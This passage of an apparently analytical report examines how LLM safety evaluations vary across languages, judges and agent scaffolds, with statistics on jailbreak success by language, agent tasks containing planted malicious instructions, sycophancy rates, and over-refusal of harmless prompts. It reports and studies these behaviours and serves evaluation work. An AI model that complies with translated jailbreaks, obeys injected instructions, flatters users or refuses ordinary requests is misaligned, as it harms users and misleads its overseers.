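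There is good evidence that LLM judges behave differently in different languages. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated English answers into five languages and asked six judges to assess each version. On violent and criminal topics, most judges gave the same safety verdict across languages about 95% of the time, but GPT-4o mini did so only 85% of the time. On topics such as financial advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent 80% of the time. Machine translation may have changed some of the answers and so caused some of these disagreements. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, judges agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time in most languages, but notably less often in Igbo.

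Few researchers have studied this problem. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers in a large archive of language research that mention LLM judges. Only 33 used them to evaluate output in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of those relied on a single judge. Some testers do check their judge's verdicts. In the joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human annotators reviewed them.

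Testers also have to decide how to count responses that are neither safe nor unsafe, such as gibberish. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled an older open model's Swahili responses as 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% if the invalid responses stay in the total and 59% if they don't. English had no invalid responses, so its rate is the same either way, and the choice changes the gap between the two languages by 18 percentage points.

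### Correcting the rates

If testers know how often the judge errs, they can work backwards to the true rate. Write $p$ for the observed unsafe rate, $s_e$ for the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe responses it catches) and $s_p$ for its specificity (the share of safe responses it passes). The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

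In the example this gives $(10.8\% - 2\%)/0.88 = 10\%$ and $(7.8\% - 2\%)/0.58 = 10\%$, so the false gap disappears.

The judge has to be better than chance, or the denominator is zero or negative. Testers also need a calibration set, a sample of responses with human labels, to estimate the two error rates. They can't build it only from responses that the judge flagged, since that would make its sensitivity look like 100%. And the correction adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that covers both the test and the calibration:

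$$SE = \frac{1}{s_e + s_p - 1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\hat{r})^2 s_p(1-s_p)}{m_0} + \frac{\hat{r}^2 s_e(1-s_e)}{m_1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test responses, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the calibration set. With 1,000 test responses and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval in language 2 is about ±5.4 pp, compared with ±1.7 pp for the uncorrected rate. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating specificity, because nine in ten responses are safe and even a small error in the false alarm rate affects all of them. Raising $m_0$ to 1,000 narrows the interval to ±3.6 pp. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first, then deciding which kind of response needs more labels.

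Calibrating the judge only in English saves on expensive human labels, but the calibration may not hold in other languages. Lee and colleagues show that a calibration can carry over to a different mix of responses if the judge's errors depend only on whether the response is truly unsafe. In the example, the judge's errors also depend on the language. Applying language 1's error rates to language 2 gives a corrected rate of 6.6%, which is further from the truth than the raw 7.8%.

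Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case of this when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 pp more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 pp behind. Correcting both models' scores with a shared calibration put it 33 pp behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Separate calibrations removed this false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 pp because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. Fiedler recommends reporting $s_e + s_p - 1$ for each model, with its uncertainty, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. This advice also makes sense for comparisons between languages.

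The correction doesn't work when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle customer transactions, in which the judge flagged no failures and human reviewers confirmed 23. When $p = 0$, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is. If a judge reports 0% unsafe responses in a language where nobody has checked it, testers need people to read a sample. If they read 300 randomly chosen responses and find none unsafe, the true rate is probably below 1%.

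## How much do safety results differ between languages?

Checking translations and judges takes people who speak the languages. Government AI safety institutes from eight countries and the EU brought such people together for a joint test that ended in February 2025, which Vij, Chua and colleagues describe in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). The institutes tested two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts in five harm categories. An LLM judge and then people who knew the language labelled the responses, and the human label was used when the two disagreed.

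On average, 85.1% of responses from one anonymised model (Model A) and 73.7% from the other (Model B) were "acceptable", meaning safe and relevant. English did slightly better than most languages, and every other language was within roughly 10 to 15% of it.

### Inside the joint exercise's averages

These averages depend heavily on jailbreak prompts, which made up 36% of the full set and were where the models did worst. Two languages had none of them:

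| Category | Full set | Farsi | Cantonese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 251 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy | 148 | 48 | 48 |
| Intellectual property | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Violent crime | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All prompts | 699 | 248 | 148 |

Suppose a model gives acceptable responses to 95% of intellectual property prompts, 90% of privacy and crime prompts and 60% of jailbreaks in every language. It would score 80% on the full set, 92% on the Farsi set and 93% on the Cantonese set. These rates are made up, but the direction of the difference is realistic because intellectual property was the strongest category in most languages. Vij and colleagues note that they may have left partly tested languages out of their headline figures. A fair comparison of Cantonese with Japanese would use only the 148 prompts that both languages had.

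Both models' results in French differed from English by only about 1 percentage point on average, because larger gaps in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Both did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of prompts about private information, but 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaks. The jailbreak gap is more reliable because it comes from 20 to 25 of 251 prompts, while the private-information gap comes from only two or three of 36.

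Both models also did worse in English than in other languages on privacy as a whole. Model A scored about 8 percentage points lower in English than in its best language, and Model B about 14 points lower. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the gap. With 148 prompts, the best language would beat English by 4 or 5 points on average even if every language had the same true rate, so Model A's result is weak evidence and Model B's is stronger. Some newer models also fail most often in English, so a real gap would not be an isolated case.

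In jailbreak tests, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japan's institute reported that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, a gap of 37 percentage points. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%, a gap of 10 points. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points, depending on the category.

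Korea's institute compared responses to the same jailbreak prompt in Korean and English. In 127 cases the attack worked in only one language, 98 times in Korean and 29 times in English. That imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Still, a tester who used only Korean prompts because Korean seemed the weaker language would have missed the 29 attacks that worked only in English.

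Models don't always respond in the language of the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. Its Cantonese result is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it could write Cantonese.

### How often the judge was wrong

The human labels also show that agreement between the judge and humans varied by language, which a fully automated test would have missed. They disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, they disagreed on 5% or less.

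Some of this disagreement doesn't affect the unsafe rate because it is only about whether a response was a refusal, which annotators also recorded. In French, the judge and the humans agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, so most of the 8.3% disagreement was probably about refusals.

The Japanese disagreement matters more. Japan's institute published the full counts for 400 prompts (all but the jailbreaks and one small privacy set):

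| | Unacceptable according to humans | Unacceptable according to the judge | Share the judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 | 41 | 51% |
| Second model | 30 | 11 | 37% |

The judge never flagged a response that the humans accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. Using the judge's labels alone, the first model's failure rate would have been 10% instead of 20%. Across languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have biased their labels towards those verdicts, so the real disagreement could be larger.

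### Agents in nine languages

The same network of institutes later tested two other models as agents in nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). In each language, each agent got 156 tasks about fraud or leaks of sensitive information, with simulated tools to carry them out. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. In others, a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. A third kind was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets that includes a password.

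The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. English averaged about 40% over the two models, 5 or 6 percentage points ahead of the other languages. Only the larger model showed this lead, which also varied between risks. With one run of 156 tasks per model, the English average has a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points, so the overall lead could be due to chance.

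These pass rates also depend on competence as well as safety. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused, and on some tasks also if it couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks ended in an execution failure. Translation added more failures. The institutes translated around 1,000 tools, and a tool could break if its name no longer matched the one in the task. A low pass rate in Telugu may therefore reflect a broken test as much as a willingness to commit fraud.

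Judging agents was harder than judging chat. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that one judge disagreed with humans about 23% of the time on average and the other about 28%. Across languages, disagreement ranged from 15% to 36% for the first judge and from 23% to 41% for the second, and it was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the chat exercise, Kiswahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement. The two exercises used different judge models, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a judge checked on chat responses in one language will also work on agents in that language. Both judges in the agent exercise were too lenient in most languages and too strict in Mandarin, so a correction estimated in one language could move the rate in another the wrong way.

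### When English is part of the average

Reports often compare English results with results for "all languages", which usually include English. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) does this. It covers 335 kinds of risk with two prompts each, in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. An LLM judge scores a refusal 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.65 in English and 0.53 over all four languages.

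The four samples are equally large, so the average for the other three languages is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.53 - 0.65}{3} = 0.49$$

The real gap is therefore 0.16 and not 0.12. With $k$ equal samples that include English, the published gap is always too small by a factor of $(k-1)/k$. The same calculation for some of the other 13 models gives:

| Model | English | All four languages | Other three | Gap |
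|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.09 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | +0.04 |

Gaps of 0.04 or less could easily be chance with samples of this size. The larger gaps are enough to change a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash is safer than GPT-4o in English but less safe in the other three languages. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.3 show no gap, but they may not be equally safe in every language, because a weakness in Japanese could cancel a strength in Spanish or Portuguese.

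GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also show no gap between languages, but for a different reason. Both score a perfect 1.00 because the companies' API moderation blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These scores are evidence about the products in four languages, but not about the underlying models.

Naphade didn't measure how many harmless requests the moderation would block, which can also vary by language. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, describe a study of filters that block text to which a model assigns a low probability. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali. In another study Mustafa and Wu reviewed, Claude was harder to misuse in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it also overreacted to more harmless requests in those languages.

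### Why IndicSafe finds so little agreement

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages, and its headline result is that safety judgments agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. That seems hard to reconcile with gaps of 10 or 15 percentage points. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health misinformation, and native speakers translated them. Ten models answered, and GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

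Much of the contrast comes from how consistency is measured. The 12.8% is the share of prompts for which all twelve versions got the same one of four labels. If each version had an independent 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would get it only $0.84^{12} \approx 12\%$ of the time. With two languages, both versions would get it about 71% of the time.

The labels make the consistency measure even stricter, because a model that answers a question harmlessly in Hindi and declines it in Odia counts as inconsistent, though neither response is unsafe. The judge's instructions also listed an "appropriate refusal" under safe while offering refusal as a separate label, so the same refusal could get either label.

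Nearly all of the inconsistency in xAI's Grok-3 was between safe, refused and ambiguous responses. Only 0.98% of its 6,000 responses were unsafe, or about 59. Even if each of those came from a different prompt, at least 441 of the 500 prompts (88%) had no unsafe response in any language. At the other extreme, the small model Qwen 1.5 gave unsafe responses 49.5% of the time.

The judge also adds noise. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was about 0.64. Given the overall mix of labels, this means the judge and the annotators gave the same label to roughly three responses in four. Kappa between two humans was only slightly higher, at 0.67. If a judge mislabelled one response in ten, independently in each language, a perfectly consistent model would get twelve matching labels only 28% of the time. Real judging errors probably repeat across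 translations of a prompt, so the effect should be smaller. Models could also write no more than 200 tokens (pieces of words), and at least one response was labelled "ambiguous" because it was incomplete.

Other figures in *IndicSafe* look much less extreme. For 63.3% of harmful prompts, most languages had the same label, and individual models' consistency scores ranged from 58% to 85%. Claude Sonnet 4's share of safe responses had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across languages, in line with the joint exercise.

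The two measures still differ, because a gap in rates shows only the net effect of language, whereas agreement reflects changes in both directions. In the Korean jailbreak comparison, all 127 cases would count as disagreements, but the gap in rates reflects only the 69 by which Korean failures outnumbered English ones. Agreement is the better measure for a developer who wants to know whether users can get round a refusal by switching language, provided safe answers and refusals count as the same result. The gap matters more for estimating an average unsafe rate.

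### Five weak languages among 38

A June 2026 study avoided judges altogether. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, most of them from 2024, in 38 languages. For each prompt they prepared two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They then scored each reply by how probable the model found it. If the whole reply has probability $p$ and is $N$ tokens long, its score is

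$$\frac{\ln p}{N}$$

Dividing by $N$ keeps a reply from losing just because it is long. The model counted as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply scored higher. These were the rates for 19 high-resource languages, 14 low-resource ones and five "zero-shot" ones, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions:

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
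|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, did slightly better in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A tester who covered only those 33 languages would have found nothing wrong. Its rate in the other five was 57%, which is hard to detect from the equally weighted average of 25% across all 38.

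The gap between languages was about as large for dangerous topics as for neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5, it was 19.8 percentage points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 on neutral topics, so training gave no extra protection on the dangerous ones.

It is less clear that the models became more eager to agree. A model that understood nothing of a language would prefer the agreeing reply about half the time, and most of the zero-shot rates are close to 50%, so the models may instead have lost the ability to tell the replies apart. This would still be a safety problem, but better language skills might fix it without any new safety training. In Khmer and Lao, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics, which is harder to explain as guessing. Even there, the agreeing replies may have used more predictable wording.

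Shah and colleagues blame the way models split text into tokens, because rates were higher in languages that needed more tokens per word. This evidence is a correlation, and they counted words by the spaces between them. Khmer, Lao and Burmese generally don't put spaces between words, so the method exaggerates the number of tokens per word in the very languages where the models did worst.

### Reporting by language, and what it costs

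In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advised developers not to combine multilingual results into a single score. It recommended reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by harm category, attack method and level of rater disagreement. It also advised developers to validate an LLM judge separately in each language before relying on it.

Most multilingual safety benchmarks already break results down by language. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu scored, 19 got full marks for doing so. Seven got none, but each of those covers only one language. Mustafa and Wu are more convincing when they complain that researchers publish the differences without analysing them. They give the example of WildGuard, a filter that detects harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content it catches with the share of its alarms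 that are correct, was 78.89% in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole) and 2.32% in Tamil. Both languages are in everyday use in Singapore, so a product there that relied on this filter would leave Tamil speakers almost unprotected. The average of the two scores, about 41%, is far from the filter's score in either language.

A single language can also be too broad a category for pooling results. The joint exercise used formal Farsi, although people often write to chatbots informally. Mustafa and Wu report that models which looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe responses much more often in colloquial Indonesian. Two thirds of the safety benchmarks they reviewed did not account for dialects or language mixing.

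Developers' reports differ in how many languages they cover. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 only in English, but it tested Claude Mythos Preview in seven languages and found minimal differences between those languages. Readers need the rates for each language and category to weigh a finding like that, because the average gap of 1 percentage point in French combined gaps of up to 8 and 10 points in opposite directions.

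Good safety tests in many languages are expensive, though publishing a breakdown by language of tests a developer has already run costs almost nothing. One African hate speech dataset covering 15 languages took more than 20 institutions to build. Another project paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts into 28 languages. Tests on weapons and hacking are even harder to produce because reviewers need both native fluency and technical expertise, and Frontier Model Forum warns that export controls may limit who can see the prompts. Each additional translator also increases the risk that dangerous material will leak.

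The Forum proposes dividing languages into tiers. A few high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of threat actors and variety of scripts and language families, would get full testing. More languages would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety check and some research funding. This approach makes sense for ordinary use, where a problem in a widely spoken language affects more people, but much less sense for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can translate a request into whichever language works best, and safeguards are often weakest in the least tested languages. The Forum accepts this and recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in other tests.

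## Do safety results hold when the scaffold changes?

Developers often test a model by sending it prompts directly, while customers use it inside a scaffold that splits up tasks, calls tools or reviews drafts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models both directly and through three scaffolds. The models were versions from February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The October 2026 revision covers 60,112 scored answers and replaces the figures in Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

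All three scaffolds are simple. In ReAct, the model can alternate between reasoning and tool use for up to five rounds. Its tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's own text. In the multi-agent scaffold, the model drafts an answer, a second call to the same model reviews the draft for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the model may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question, and a final call combines their answers.

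The questions come from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | choosing the answer a short passage supports, or "unknown" if the passage doesn't say, instead of relying on a stereotype |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | choosing the true answer over common misconceptions |
| Sycophancy | 500 | choosing an answer that resists the opinion the user has expressed |
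| XSTest/OR-Bench | 500 | answering 375 harmless prompts that look suspicious and refusing 125 harmful ones |

The first three are multiple-choice, so a program can read off the chosen letter. An LLM judge scores the fourth. The study reports the share of safe answers, so higher scores are better.

### Two averages that pass an equivalence test

Across all four benchmarks, models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Compared with direct calls, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, and by 7.3 points with map-reduce, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

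Gringras had fixed an equivalence margin of 2 pp before collecting the data. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both pass the test (TOST), with 90% intervals of −1.2 to −0.3 pp and −1.4 to −0.3 pp. But the same test applied to each benchmark separately gives only four passes out of twelve:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (pass) | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (pass) | +4.1 | −19.4 |
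| Sycophancy | +0.3 (pass) | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 (pass) | +6.7 |

The multi-agent average is small mainly because a large loss on BBQ cancels gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. The average therefore depends on how many questions each benchmark happened to contribute. BBQ supplied about 32% of the results. If it had supplied more than about 44%, with the other three benchmarks in the same proportions to each other, the average loss would have exceeded 2 percentage points.

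The critic also seems to have lowered BBQ scores by making the models too cautious, which the benchmark counts as an error but most people wouldn't call a rise in bias. When the passage didn't contain the answer, models with a critic chose "unknown" slightly more often than models without one (98.6% against 96.8%). When the passage did contain the answer, adding a critic reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%.

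The gain on XSTest/OR-Bench under map-reduce is misleading in a different way. Three quarters of the benchmark's prompts are harmless, so a model can raise its score by refusing fewer prompts of every kind. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of the harmless prompts, down from 57.1%. But Llama 4 refused 83.2% of the harmful ones, down from 94.4%, which means it failed to refuse 21 of the 125 instead of 7. A 4 pp improvement on the harmless prompts would be enough to hide that drop in the overall score.

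Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out within a single benchmark. On a separate control test of facts about AI, the map-reduce scaffold changed whether the answer was right for 30.9% of items, but the overall score fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

### When models move in opposite directions

The averages over models hide as much as the averages over benchmarks. These are the safe rates for direct calls and the changes in percentage points under each scaffold:

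| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both pass the equivalence test on average, but under each of them, half of the models' safety scores changed by more than 2 percentage points (pp). Under map-reduce, Llama 4 goes from 3 pp behind DeepSeek to 13 pp ahead. Gemini's results leave out sycophancy because an older Gemini model was mistakenly used for those questions.

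The models disagree most on sycophancy under map-reduce:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp |
| Pooled | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 pp |

(The pooled change is slightly higher here than in the benchmark table, which uses only items with a result in both conditions.)

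The Gail and Simon test can show whether this is a real change of direction or just noise. It needs a standard error for each model's change. A cautious choice treats the two conditions as separate samples of 500 items and assumes a rate of 50%, where sampling error is largest:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 3.2\,\text{pp}$$

The sums for the models that got worse and the models that got better are then

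$$S^- = \left(\frac{16.8}{3.2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{4.2}{3.2}\right)^2 \approx 29.3$$

$$S^+ = \left(\frac{18.8}{3.2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{3.3}{3.2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1.2}{3.2}\right)^2 \approx 35.7$$

The smaller sum, 29.3, is far above the critical value of 6.50 for five groups. The p-value is about one in a million, so the result is still significant after accounting for this being the most striking of twelve combinations of benchmark and scaffold. The interaction is qualitative, and the pooled estimate of +0.4 pp is not accurate for either Opus or Llama.

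But the reversal depends on Opus. Without it, the smaller sum is 1.7, well below the 5.43 needed for four groups. Formatting may also explain part of Opus's decline. Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers were unreadable under map-reduce, compared with 0.3% for direct calls. Excluding unreadable answers reduces Opus's loss over the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 pp.

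Equivalence tests on pooled data do little to guard against this kind of cancellation. Under map-reduce, the 90% interval for the pooled change in sycophancy runs from −1.5 to 2.1 pp, which fails the equivalence test by less than 0.1 pp. ReAct passed on sycophancy even though DeepSeek's score rose by 6.8 pp. The pooled figure also depends on which models are included. The earlier post, which still included the mistaken Gemini answers, put the gain under map-reduce at 2.1 pp or more.

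The same scaffold pushed the two models in opposite directions, possibly because each model writes its own sub-questions. In these tests, users describe themselves before asking for an opinion. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of items, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. Opus resisted sycophancy 46.0% of the time when it left these details out, close to its rate for direct calls, but 18.7% of the time when it included them. Llama 4's rates were 35.8% without these details and 12.4% with them. The explanation is plausible, but Gringras looked for it after seeing the results, and the items where a model mentions politics may simply be the ones most likely to draw sycophantic answers from it.

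### What the workers don't see

Much of the map-reduce loss on multiple-choice tests seems to come from the scaffold failing to pass the answer options to the workers. Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. The final call did receive the options, so it had to match the workers' answers to a list that most workers had not been given.

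To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker, with an instruction to consider them, and reran 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models:

| Model | Safe, direct | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
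| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For Opus, restoring the options recovered 29 of the 32 lost answers. The recovered shares are imprecise (the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%), and the added instruction may have helped by itself, but missing options probably explain a large part of the drop for most of these models. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the drop well. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 pp, while map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30 pp on the same items.

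The revision no longer supports the earlier post's stronger conclusion that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding." BBQ scores fell by 8.3 pp under map-reduce. If map-reduce merely turned a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one, they should have risen, because models do better on open-ended BBQ questions. At least part of the drop seems to come from the mismatch between the workers' task and the final call's task, but Gringras can't say how much has other causes.

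The wording of the scaffold's internal instructions also affects scores. In another experiment, Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in what they asked the model to do. A neutral chain changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 pp in every model. A chain that aggressively asked the model to review its answer for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 pp for Opus and 22 pp for Mistral. On TruthfulQA, an aggressive check for misconceptions raised accuracy in all six, by up to 18.7 pp.

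A scaffold's name is therefore a poor guide to its effects. In a small comparison on 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost 28 percentage points. A map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a common framework for such systems, lost only 4 points, and its workers could see the original question. A tester who pooled the two as "map-reduce" would be averaging results from a scaffold with a serious fault and one without it.

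### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions

Gringras also tested the effect of question format more directly. Five models answered 220 questions in a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version, both directly and through a scaffold that showed every worker the whole question. That scaffold barely changed the pooled scores, but the format did:

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
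|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

Models score about 5 to 20 percentage points higher on the open-ended version of the safety tests than on the multiple-choice version, but the gap depends on the model. On sycophancy, it was 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 points for Opus, so GPT-5.2 had the best score on the multiple-choice version (57.1%) and Opus had the best score on the open-ended version (75.0%).

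The two versions differ in scoring as well as answer format, because a program reads the chosen letter in one and an LLM judge marks the written answer in the other. A lenient judge could therefore produce a gap even if the models behaved identically. The earlier post argued that the two control tests made this unlikely, since their open-ended scores didn't go up. That rules out a judge that is equally lenient about everything. But each test had its own marking instructions, so the judge could still be lenient on sycophancy and strict on general knowledge. The check on the open-ended safety scores was also limited, with a language model reviewing 30 BBQ answers. Human markers who don't know which model wrote each answer would provide stronger evidence.

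The earlier post reported a 16.2 pp gap between the multiple-choice and open-ended scores on BBQ. The revision raised the multiple-choice score from 83.0% to 94.3% and left the open-ended score unchanged. This 11.3 pp correction is more than twice the remaining gap of 4.9 pp.

Other scoring choices had similar effects. When Gringras detected refusals with a keyword search instead of an LLM judge, four of five exploratory findings appeared, reversed or looked stronger than they should have. In a side test of commercial frameworks, one program misread the pronoun "I" as an answer option. The bug affected frameworks that produced long answers but not those that produced single letters. Fixing it cut the gap between two of the frameworks from 48 percentage points to 15. Anyone comparing scaffolds should therefore read some raw answers from each, since scaffolds change the style of an answer as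 well as its content.

### How far these results apply

The four benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. None of them measures whether an agent deletes files, leaks passwords or helps someone make a weapon.

ReAct's small average effect is also weak evidence about agents that search the web or run code for an hour. The scaffold calls the model a second time only if the model uses a tool, and models used one in 24% of runs. In the other 76%, ReAct was a single call with a different prompt.

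Gringras built the testing pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, so many small choices about prompts and answer formats could have favoured Opus. Excluding Opus reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 percentage points, so that finding doesn't depend on Opus. The reversal on sycophancy does, but a bias towards Opus is unlikely to explain it, since Opus is the model that got worse. Gringras asks for an independent replication with a pipeline built using a different model.

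### The same pattern in coding agents

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a test of real coding tools, provides stronger evidence for the general finding. It tests 11 models on 212 risky programming tasks in up to five scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Some tasks are openly harmful requests, while others have the danger hidden in files or search results. Programs, rather than an LLM judge, check whether harm occurred, for example whether a secret reached an outside server.

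An agent can also avoid harm by being too incompetent to cause any. To deal with this, Feng and colleagues paired each task with a harmless twin and counted only tasks whose twin the agent completed in all four attempts. A task counts as harmful if any of four runs causes harm, which gives higher rates than counting single runs would. These are the harm rates for some of the models:

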